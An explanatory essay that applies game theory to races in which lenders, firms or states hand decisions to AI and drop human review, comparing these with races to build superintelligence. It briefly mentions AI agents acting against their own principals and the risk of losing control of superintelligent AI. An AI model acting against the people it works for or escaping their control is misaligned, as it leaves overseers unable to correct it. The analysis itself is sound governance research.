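# How races to delegate decisions to AI can be turned into stable cooperation

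## What a delegation race is and what would count as ending it

In a delegation race, firms, agencies or states hand decisions to artificial intelligence because their rivals do or might, and all end up worse off than if all had held back. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on AI governance use it to explain how people could lose control of lending, hiring or defence without anyone intending to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that cede control to AI, perhaps so far that they can no longer compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same argument about markets and extends it to armed forces, where removing the AI would endanger the country's security. Both works forecast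 from incentives rather than measuring a race already under way.

Delegation here means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make or check. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the word more broadly in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, for any handing over of a task together with authority, responsibility and accountability, including from one AI system to another. The principal is the firm, agency or state on whose behalf the AI decides. Human review means that a person examines the AI's decision and can change it before it takes effect. Restraint means keeping that review even though dropping it would bring a private gain.

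Consumer lending shows how far delegation can go. Upstart, an online lending marketplace that serves banks, states that more than 91% of its loans involve no human work on its side. PYMNTS, in *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025. The figure covers only loans made, so it does not measure how many refusals a person reviewed. Mistakes are hardest to detect in refusals, because no one learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Financial firms in Britain were more cautious in 2024. The Bank of England's survey of firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found some automated decision-making in 55% of reported AI uses but full autonomy in only 2%. Those data are now old, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* notes that a new survey is under way.

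None of this establishes that lenders are in a race. A race would produce heavy automation, but so would software that did the job better and benefited everybody. To tell which is happening, one has to ask what each lender would earn if its rivals behaved differently.

### Two lenders

Suppose two lenders of equal size compete for the same borrowers. Each uses an AI system to score applications and employs people who review every refusal and can reverse it. Every year, each lender decides whether to keep its reviewers. The table shows the yearly payoffs, with Lender A's first in each cell. A payoff is a single number for how good an outcome is overall for a lender. The numbers are invented.

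| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A drops review | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping them. If B drops its reviewers, A earns 1 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. Dropping review is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that does better than the alternatives whatever the other party does. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop review and earn 4 each.

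That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If A rehired its reviewers while B did not, A would fall from 4 to 1. Both keeping review is not an equilibrium, because either lender would gain 2 by dropping it alone. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, because each lender does better by dropping review whatever its rival does, yet both prefer that both keep it.

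The trouble arises because each lender gains by dropping review while the other bears a larger loss. If A drops review while B keeps it, A gains 2 and B loses 5. If A drops it after B already has, A gains 3 and B loses 4. Promising each other to keep their reviewers would not help, because a lender that broke the promise while the other kept it would still get 8 instead of 6. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) likewise conclude in *The AI Layoff Trap* that no voluntary agreement among firms is self-enforcing where automation is a dominant strategy.

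Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a game with the same ordering of payoffs, in which individual users either verify an AI's output or accept it unchecked to save time. Hila calls the bad outcome delegation lock-in, in which careful users gradually start accepting unchecked output because not doing so puts them at a disadvantage once most others have stopped checking. Hila also assumes the payoff ordering, and the players are individuals rather than lenders, so the paper offers a parallel to the lenders' game but no evidence for it.

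Better-behaved AI would not solve the problem, as a formal result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shows. The paper defines a delegation game as a triple (*S*, *u*, *û*), where *S* contains the possible combinations of the AI agents' strategies, *u* gives the agents' payoffs and *û* gives the payoffs of their principals, who do not play but live with the result. The game can go wrong through a failure of control, when an agent acts against its own principal's wishes, or a failure of cooperation, when faithful agents get in each other's way. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both cars take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and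 score 3, although splitting up would have averaged 4.

The paper also proves that a game's only equilibrium can be very bad for the principals even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and pursues them without error. The lenders are in that position, since they earn 4 even if their software does exactly what each of them wants. In the formal delegation game, though, every principal has already delegated everything and takes no further action, while a delegation race concerns the earlier choice of whether to delegate at all.

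### What the example takes for granted

The table assumes that two lenders with reviewers do better than two lenders without them. Competition alone does not guarantee this. If the reviewers' wages were the only difference, both lenders would make more money if they dismissed them.

The numbers could arise as follows. A lender that drops review saves the reviewers' wages, cuts its interest rate and takes borrowers from its rival, so it gets 8 and the rival gets 1. When both drop review, both cut rates, neither takes borrowers from the other, and most of the saving goes to customers. The lenders still bear the damage from uncorrected refusals. Much of it falls on the whole trade, because sound borrowers stop applying anywhere and regulators tighten the rules for everyone. Each lender counted only its own share of that damage when it let its reviewers go.

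So the example depends on three conditions. Unreviewed errors must be frequent and costly, a good part of the cost must fall on lenders other than the one responsible, and reviewers must correct the errors. If any of these conditions fails, the dilemma may disappear. For example, if the software became so accurate that two lenders without reviewers earned 7 each, with the other numbers unchanged, dropping review would still be dominant, but an agreement to keep reviewers would now cost each lender 1.

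Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a dilemma of this kind can arise when firms screen applicants. In their model, two firms rank the same pool of applicants, each using either its own human evaluators or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the best remaining applicant on its list. Under two conditions on how ranking errors occur, there is a level of algorithmic accuracy at which using the algorithm is strictly dominant for each firm, even though both would do better if both used people. This can happen without a price war or public scandal because a shared algorithm repeats its mistakes. The firm that picks second gets the next name on the same flawed list, whereas its own evaluators would have ranked the applicants independently.

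The loss in that model is small. In one example with three applicants, the firms together do about 4% worse than they would with human evaluators, and in another with three firms, each gets roughly 0.551 instead of 0.552. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss altogether. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later showed that at any equilibrium the firms together get at least half of the best achievable total, provided that no applicant has negative value and that every source of advice orders any two applicants correctly more often than not. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also argues that the harm can only be modest where firms choose freely whether to adopt the common tool. In the lenders' game, the total falls by a third, from 12 to 8. For those numbers to apply to a real credit market, most of that loss would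 have to come from shared damage of the kind described above, because repeated errors alone seem unlikely to cause it.

The lending example also differs from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because the lenders use people to check the algorithm, whereas the model's firms use people instead of it. A reviewer adds a fresh look only by forming an independent view. If both lenders' reviewers approve everything, the lenders pay for review and still make the algorithm's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it. It also warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

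Sometimes delegation is the cooperative choice. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, reports that groups that had to reach a common target to avoid a loss succeeded more often when members let software agents play for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, some players could hand their bargaining to an AI delegate. Players who didn't use it averaged 0.218 in those games, against 0.201 for those who did, and the paper describes a dilemma in which the group delegates too little. A policy of favouring human decisions for their own sake would have left the groups in both studies worse off.

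### Races to develop AI and races to delegate to it

Most formal models of competition over AI concern the race to build more capable systems, not the race to delegate decisions to them. They are useful here only if applied with care.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms developing a technology, where each advance by the leading firm raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops developing it still earns from what it has already built. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from January 2026 by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both favoured a pause provided all competitors paused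 too.

When lenders delegate decisions to AI, the harm comes from using it and recurs with every wrongly refused loan. Stopping is also reversible, since a lender that keeps its reviewers this year can dismiss them next year. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops can never start again, and its rival sees the stop at once, which lets the two firms halt at a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh's result therefore does not carry over to lenders unchanged.

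The loss of people who can review decisions may be the irreversible part of a delegation race. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and workers who stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task, which makes the takeover more likely. A lender that dismissed its credit officers ten years ago cannot simply decide to bring back human review.

The rewards differ too. Lenders compete for each year's business, with no finish line or final prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a typical development race between two companies, in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1.0 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round. When it ends, the companies share a prize or one of them wins it. Unsafe steps are better in every round. Their only drawback is a growing risk that the company loses everything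 it has earned, including the prize.

Who bears the harm is, I think, the difference with the largest consequences.

In the development models, the racers stand to lose everything, and fear of that can slow them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when the risk is low and firms care little about the future, firms that start tied race forever in every equilibrium, while higher risk or greater patience leaves more room for a slower pace. In lending, a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the general pattern: firms keep the gains from automation and push the worst risks onto others. If refusals became twice as harmful to applicants, the payoffs in the table might not change, and the lenders would have no new reason to hold back.

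### Four tests for a remedy

Proposed remedies range from repeated dealings between the same rivals to taxes and mandated review. The same four questions apply to each.

In the table, a lender gains 2 by dropping review while its rival keeps it. To make restraint an equilibrium, a remedy has to eliminate that gain, whether through a penalty, the prospect of retaliation or customers who pay more for reviewed decisions.

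Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium without being the only one, or the one the parties will reach. Suppose a lender that drops review pays a penalty of 2.5. Dropping review alone now earns it 5.5, less than the 6 it earns when both keep review, so mutual restraint holds once it is in place. But if both have dropped review, each earns 1.5, and a lender that rehired its reviewers alone would earn 1. Both outcomes are now equilibria, a pattern known as a stag hunt, and lenders who start without reviewers may stay without them. Only a penalty above 3 makes keeping review the better choice whatever the rival does.

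Restraint may not survive mistakes, new entrants or cheaper AI. A lender may wrongly conclude that its rival has dropped review and retaliate. A third lender may open with no reviewers and no part in any agreement. Cheaper AI can raise the payoff for being the only lender to drop review from 8 to 10. A penalty of 3, which was previously enough to deter this, then leaves the lender with 7 and a reason to defect. Better AI may also remove the case for restraint, as when two lenders without reviewers earn 7 each. A remedy that cannot be relaxed then becomes a burden.

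Moving from mutual delegation to mutual restraint is worth 2 a year to each lender, so a scheme that costs each of them more than that in inspections, paperwork and mistaken penalties leaves them worse off than the race did. Lenders also lose some good automation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks differ in how easily one can verify the result and undo the effects, and a rule that puts a person on every decision requires as much human review for the easy cases as for the hard ones. The table also leaves out borrowers, who suffer the wrongful refusals but get lower rates when lenders compete. Rivals who meet to agree on reviewers could easily go on to agree on rates.

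## Repeated dealings between the same rivals

The two lenders drop their reviewers because neither lender's earnings next year depend on what it does this year. Real lenders meet the same rivals year after year, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Fear of that response can outweigh the gain of 2 from being the only lender to drop review.

Suppose each lender keeps review until its rival drops it, and then drops it for good. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. While both lenders keep review, each earns 6 a year. A lender that drops review first earns 8 that year but only 4 in every later year, because its rival then drops review too.

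Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a lender gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A payoff t years away has weight δᵗ. The factor reflects both impatience and doubt that the rivalry will continue. A lender that discounts at 10% a year and sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the rivalry ends has a δ of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

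Let T be the payoff for delegating alone (8), R the payoff for mutual restraint (6) and P the payoff for mutual delegation (4). Receiving R every year is worth R/(1 − δ) today, so neither lender gains by breaking the rule if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example this is 2/4, or 0.5. At a δ of 0.8, keeping review is worth 30 and dropping it is worth 24, so the rivals keep it. At 0.4, keeping review is worth 10 and dropping it is worth about 10.7, so they drop it.

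The threat is credible because carrying it out is in the lender's own interest. Once A has dropped review and will never restore it, B earns 4 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Neither lender needs a contract or a court to enforce the arrangement, and rivals can keep prices high without a formal agreement in the same way.

Cheaper AI makes the condition harder to meet. If it raises T from 8 to 10, the threshold rises to 4/6, or about 0.67. Two lenders with a δ of 0.6 could sustain review at the old payoffs but not at the new ones.

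### Shorter punishments

A grim trigger allows no mistakes. If B wrongly concludes that A has dismissed its reviewers, both lenders end up without review for ever. A more forgiving rule is to drop review for *k* years after a breach and then restore it. It deters a breach if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With the lenders' payoffs, the sum of the powers of δ must reach 1. One year of punishment is never enough, since δ is below 1. Two years are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. If T rises to 10, two years are no longer enough at any δ, and three are enough only if δ is above 0.81.

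Tit for tat, the rule of copying whatever the rival did last year, handles mistakes badly, though it looks even more forgiving. After one mistaken breach, the lenders take turns being the only one to drop review, so each earns 8 one year and 1 the next, an average of 4.5. The threat to retaliate is also weak, because above a δ of 0.4 a lender whose rival has just dropped review does better by overlooking the breach than by starting that cycle.

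Forgiveness preserves much more of the gain from mutual restraint when mistakes happen. With a δ of 0.9 and no false alarms, mutual restraint would be worth 20 more to each lender than mutual delegation, in present value. If there is a 5% chance each year of a false alarm that sets off the punishment, that advantage falls to about 18.4 under two-year punishments and 13.8 under permanent ones.

### The folk theorem

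These calculations illustrate the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. If a game has no known end and δ is close enough to 1, two players can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of choices could produce, provided each gets more than it could guarantee itself against a rival determined to hurt it. A lender can guarantee itself 4 by dropping review, so patient lenders can sustain 6 each.

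Repeated dealings can also sustain much less attractive arrangements. Suppose both lenders keep review for two years, B alone drops it in the third, and the cycle repeats. A averages 4.33 a year and B 6.67. At a δ of 0.95, this is an equilibrium if any departure leads both to drop review permanently, because A would then get only 4 a year. Both dropping review every year also remains an equilibrium, however patient the lenders are, because neither has a reason to keep review if it expects the other to delegate regardless.

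Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The folk theorem shows that patient rivals can keep review, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

### Known endings and random ones

Restraint breaks down if the lenders know when their rivalry will end. If they know that year ten is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect that year, so both drop review. Nothing they do in year nine can change that, so both drop it in year nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. People do not reason this strictly. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that in games of fixed length, subjects often cooperate far more in the first round than in the last. But a lender whose owners plan to sell it in two years is close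 to its own last round, even if the market continues.

An unknown end date harms cooperation less than a known one, because there is always some chance of another round. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models this case. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In each round, each country either develops at a baseline pace or accelerates by taking less care over risk. The game ends when AGI arrives, and the probability that it does not arrive in a given round is *p*.

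If either country is accelerating when AGI arrives, both bear a cost *c*. A country that accelerates alone in that final round gains *G*, the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's payoff and the runner-up's. If the countries chose only once, they would face a prisoner's dilemma whenever *G* exceeded *c*.

In the repeated version, countries also earn something in each round without AGI: *C* each if both go slowly, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. With a grim trigger, the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive for restraint simplifies to

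c + (C − D)·p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

The left side is the country's eventual loss from a breach. All of *c* appears there because, once both countries accelerate permanently, the AGI that arrives is certain to be the risky kind. The right side is what the country gains in the round when it commits the breach.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the expected length of the race matters. Suppose *G* = 16, *c* = 10, *C* = 3, *D* = 2 and *F* = 4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 3.4, so restraint holds easily. If the chance is 80%, the left side is 10.25 and the right side is 13.2, so restraint fails. As *p* approaches 1, restraint requires only that *C* exceed *D*.

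The formula applies to developing AI but not to lending, which has no final prize. In both, though, rivals have less reason to cooperate when they expect the competition to end soon. If lenders expect one firm to take the whole market soon, they have little future business with each other to protect.

### Changing payoffs and more rivals

The lenders' condition also assumes that the payoffs stay the same. Suppose δ is 0.6 and both lenders know that cheaper AI will raise T from 8 to 10 next year and keep it there. The threshold will then be 0.67, so both will drop review next year whatever happens now. Since keeping review today can't preserve it next year, both drop it now, a year before the cheaper AI arrives, although they could have kept it indefinitely at today's payoffs.

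Better AI can also weaken the threat of retaliation. If two lenders without reviewers come to earn 5 each instead of 4, retaliation hurts less and the threshold again rises to 0.67. If T also rises to 10, the threshold becomes 0.8. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI fixed from round to round but acknowledge that accumulating research could raise it, in which case restraint that looks stable early in a race may also not last.

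More rivals raise the threshold, though perhaps less than one would expect. The model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allows a calculation. In it, a firm saves *s* on each task it automates, while the displaced workers' lost spending costs the industry ℓ, shared equally among *N* firms. The harm therefore comes from lost wages rather than missing oversight, but the incentives have the same form. Their firms choose only once. If the same firms chose every year and saw each other's choices, a grim trigger would work, in the version without adjustment costs, when

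δ ≥ (s − ℓ/N)/(ℓ − ℓ/N).

If *s* is 60% of ℓ, the threshold is 0.2 for two firms and 0.5 for five. It never exceeds 0.6, however many firms there are, so in this calculation a large number of firms does not by itself rule out restraint.

The calculation assumes, however, that everyone notices when one small firm automates, and that all the others then abandon restraint to punish it. Both assumptions are implausible in a crowded market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves argue that large numbers make breaches harder to detect and punishment harder to sustain. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models with many players, likewise stresses what participants know about each other and which punishments are feasible. In a market of fifty lenders, B's retaliation against A falls mostly on the 48 that did nothing wrong, whereas with only two lenders it falls entirely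 on A.

### When delegation cannot be undone

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make a more basic objection to relying on retaliation. They argue that automation involves large sunk costs and is hard to reverse, so retaliation cannot undo a breach even in a repeated game. A firm that holds back while its rivals automate also loses market share.

The objection is strong in the lenders' case. Suppose A dismisses its reviewers, rebuilds its loan process around the software and wins borrowers with lower rates. When B does the same a year later, A does not rehire anyone, and B may not recover the borrowers it lost. The threat of retaliation is not necessarily empty, even if retaliation repairs nothing.

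But retaliation can deter the first mover without repairing anything, as long as it leaves that lender worse off than if it had kept review. The grim trigger already assumes that neither lender will ever restore its reviewers, so making delegation irreversible leaves the threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Sunk costs can even make cooperation easier to sustain. If switching to unreviewed lending costs 1 up front, the first mover's initial payoff falls from 8 to 7 and the threshold falls to 0.33. B would still retaliate, since paying 1 once is better than losing 3 every year by keeping review.

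The point about market share is harder to answer. If A keeps some of the borrowers it won, so that it earns 5 a year instead of 4 after B follows, the threshold rises to 0.67. If A keeps enough of them to earn 6 a year, no degree of patience will stop it from going first. So the objection holds where the advantage of going first lasts after the rival responds.

Lenders' customers can compare offers each time they borrow, which probably limits that advantage. It would last longer in a business where customers rarely switch, or where early use of the software produces data that keep it ahead. It could be decisive between states if the first to delegate military decisions could prevent the other from catching up. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is much more pessimistic about repetition than Abraham and colleagues are.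 Root models the United States and China, starting from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition more unstable. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when Root adds cumulative catastrophic risks.

Irreversibility does prevent lenders from recovering from mistakes. After a two-year punishment, lenders have to rehire their reviewers. If skilled reviewers are no longer available, a single false alarm ends review permanently. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of false alarms, this lowers the value of restraint from 18.4 to 13.8. Lenders that have already lost their reviewers are in a worse position still, because they have no review to keep and so can't credibly promise to keep it as long as the rival does.

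### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Economists have tested the theory in the laboratory by paying people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the players know, and this probability serves as the discount factor. In early experiments, raising it increased cooperation less than hoped. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had subjects play one repeated game per treatment against a pre-programmed opponent. Raising the probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%.

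Later experimenters let people play many repeated games in a row and found much larger effects. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length, and found significantly less opportunistic behaviour when the ending was random. People cooperated four times as often when each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another as they did in games played once.

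Dal Bó and Fréchette then pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They used the results to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have seen with more experienced players. The table gives the share of players who cooperate in the first round of a game.

| Probability of continuing | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, observed | 19% | 30% | 36% |
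| Estimate, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

As people gain experience with a repeated game, they learn to defect if it probably won't last, but many learn to cooperate if it probably will.

Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same split in an experiment that combined two continuation probabilities, 0.5 and 0.75, with three sets of payoffs. By the formula above, cooperation could be an equilibrium in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience. So the discount-factor condition does seem to matter for what people do, even if they don't know about it.

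Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. In the pooled data, cooperation rates are high only where cooperating remains attractive despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do. The lenders' game is not especially favourable in this respect. Putting its payoffs into Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for the fifteenth game gives a first-round cooperation rate of about 29% at a δ of 0.5, the lowest value at which the theory allows restraint. The rate is about 50% at 0.75 and 63% at 0.9. Even at 0.9, if two such players chose independently, both would cooperate in the first round only about 39% of the time. With T at 10, the individual rate at 0.9 falls to about 47%.

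These figures are a rough guide to how lenders would behave. The subjects were individuals rather than firms, and each saw exactly what the other had done after every round, while a lender may take a year or more to notice that its rival has removed its reviewers. The estimates also show that subjects cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating alone. The grim-trigger condition leaves this loss out, because the payoff of 1 for being the only lender to keep review is not part of (T − R)/(T − P).

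## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and which equilibrium is reached

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lender earns more by dropping its reviewers whatever its rival does, so it has no need to predict the rival's choice. That prediction starts to matter once a penalty or the threat of retaliation has made mutual restraint an equilibrium, because a lender that keeps its reviewers while its rival drops them earns only 1.

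### What a penalty does to the game

Let L be the expected penalty, the average amount a lender pays per year in liability, taxes or fines for delegating. This table subtracts L from the payoffs of any lender that drops review.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 1, 8 − L |
| A drops review | 8 − L, 1 | 4 − L, 4 − L |

If B keeps review, A does better to keep it too once L is above 2. If B drops review, A does better to keep it only once L is above 3.

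Below 2, the lenders are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 3, keeping review is the dominant strategy. Between 2 and 3, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to do what the other does. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, while any one can leave and catch a hare alone.

The middle range of penalties produces a stag hunt because a lender that is alone in keeping its reviewers earns so little. If that lender earned 2 instead of 1, perhaps because some borrowers stayed loyal, the middle range would disappear and any penalty above 2 would make restraint dominant.

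### How sure a lender has to be

Suppose A thinks that B will keep review with probability *q*. Keeping review is then worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*) to A, or 1 + 5*q*. Dropping it is worth (8 − L)*q* + (4 − L)(1 − *q*), or 4 − L + 4*q*. A keeps review if

q ≥ 3 − L.

With a penalty of 2.2, A has to be at least 80% sure that B will keep review. If A is only 70% sure, it expects 4.5 from keeping review and 4.6 from dropping it, so it drops review. B may well reason the same way. Both then earn 1.8 instead of 6, even though neither wanted to exploit the other. Fudenberg and Koh study a development race in which behaviour likewise divides into regions of low, intermediate and high trust when firms believe that a rival may never stop.

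Game theorists have two standards for comparing equilibria in such a game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if everyone does better in it than in the other one. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant at every penalty between 2 and 3. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the other standard, risk dominance, in 1988. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. For the lenders, restraint is risk-dominant only if L is above 2.5.

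When L is between 2 and 2.5, the standards disagree, and theory gives a reason to expect lenders to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. The reason comes from global games, introduced by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in 1993, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. Suppose each lender's lawyers estimate L with a small error. A lender whose estimate is well above 3 keeps review whatever it expects its rival to do. A lender whose estimate is 2.95 needs only 5% confidence that its rival will keep review. The rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a fair chance that it is above 3, and this lender keeps review too. A lender with an estimate of 2.9 can then expect a rival at 2.95 to keep review, and the same reasoning continues to lower estimates.

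The chain of reasoning stops at an estimate of 2.5. A lender with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a one-half chance that the rival will keep review, which is just enough to make keeping review worthwhile. The same reasoning works upwards from estimates below 2, where every lender drops review, and stops at the same point. A small amount of private uncertainty therefore leaves a single prediction where the original game had two equilibria. Both equilibria would return if the lenders read the exact penalty in a published rule and each knew that the other had read it.

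A regulator who aimed only to make mutual restraint an equilibrium could set a penalty of 2.1 and see no change in behaviour, because each lender would still need to be 90% sure that the other would show restraint before doing so itself. With a penalty of 2.6, each lender would need to be 40% sure.

### Retaliation creates the same problem

Repeated dealings can turn the lenders' prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any penalty. Suppose each lender chooses at the outset between a grim trigger and dropping review every year. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) illustrates how to write the whole repeated game as one table of average discounted payoffs. Here is the lenders' table at a discount factor δ of 0.8.

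| | B uses a grim trigger | B always drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A uses a grim trigger | 6, 6 | 3.4, 4.8 |
| A always drops review | 4.8, 3.4 | 4, 4 |

A lender should choose the grim trigger if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 3(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). At a δ of 0.5, the lowest value at which restraint is an equilibrium, this threshold is 1, so a lender with any doubt about its rival should drop review. The threshold falls to one half at a δ of 5/7, or about 0.71, and restraint is risk-dominant only above that value. At a δ of 0.9, the threshold is about 16%.

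This calculation includes the payoff for being the only lender to keep review, which the grim-trigger condition leaves out. If that payoff rose from 1 to 3, restraint would still need a δ of at least 0.5 to be an equilibrium, but it would become risk-dominant at 0.6 instead of 0.71. Protecting a lender that holds back alone can therefore make cooperation more likely without reducing anyone's temptation to cheat.

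### What people do in coordination games

People in laboratory experiments respond to this kind of risk. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, analysed the choices of 996 experienced players in 18 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each version, they calculated how confident a player had to be that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. Cooperation was consistently low when the required confidence was above one half, and rose as it fell below that level.

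Cooperation did not rise quickly, though. Where players needed to be one-third sure that the other would cooperate, as the lenders do at a δ of 0.8, only about half cooperated in the first round, and cooperation in later rounds was about 37%. Where they needed to be only 4% sure, both figures were above 80%. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already concluded from their own experiment that cooperation prevails only under stricter conditions than risk dominance.

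Restraint is riskier in larger groups if it benefits a lender only when every rival also shows it. At a penalty of 2.6, a lender with one rival must be at least 40% sure that the rival will show restraint for its own restraint to be worthwhile. With three rivals whose choices are independent, it must be 74% sure of each, and with nine rivals, 90% sure of each.

Vespa and colleagues tested this with groups of two, four and ten, in which a single defector spoiled the result for everyone else. When the payoffs stayed the same, larger groups cooperated less. The researchers also compared pairs, who gave up $9 by cooperating in a round, with groups of four, who gave up only $1. The theory predicts equal cooperation in both cases, because the lower cost exactly offsets the larger group. That prediction held for continuing cooperation but was less accurate for the first round.

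*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) provides the classic evidence on group size, using a minimum-effort game. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on the player's own number and the lowest number in the group. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. When all chose 7, nobody could gain by choosing a lower number, yet in groups of 14 to 16 people the minimum soon fell to 1. Most pairs who stayed together reached 7.

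A real credit market is probably less fragile than these games. When one small lender among fifty dismisses its reviewers, the others lose a few borrowers but not the whole benefit of restraint. A large lender that did the same could do much more damage.

Talking can help players cooperate. In one of Vespa and colleagues' settings, fewer than 1% of choices after the first round were cooperative. When players could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95% cooperated in the first round and 80% later on. But the effect disappeared when the discount factor made cooperation only barely an equilibrium. So conversation can give lenders confidence in each other, but it can't replace the penalty or the patience that makes restraint worthwhile.

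### Is the race to superintelligence a stag hunt?

The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is central to a dispute about developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that fear of being left behind would make any arms-control agreement "extremely unstable". Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against this view in *The Manhattan Trap*, saying that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it also raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

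*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues for the claim in its title with a very simple model. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the other side gets −W. The winner fails to keep control with probability *p*, in which case both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

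When the rival does not build, building is worth (1 − p)W − p|D| and holding back is worth 0. Holding back is therefore better if

p > W/(W + |D|).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%, roughly the figure given by Hunter Ash, an opponent of an agreement. The crossover falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have publicly put the risk at 10% or more.

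If the rival builds, however, building is always better, by (1 − p)W, because the danger is the same whether or not a second side joins in, and holding back only gives up the chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues found the same result in every version of their model. So above the crossover the race is a stag hunt, and restraint is not dominant at any risk short of certainty.

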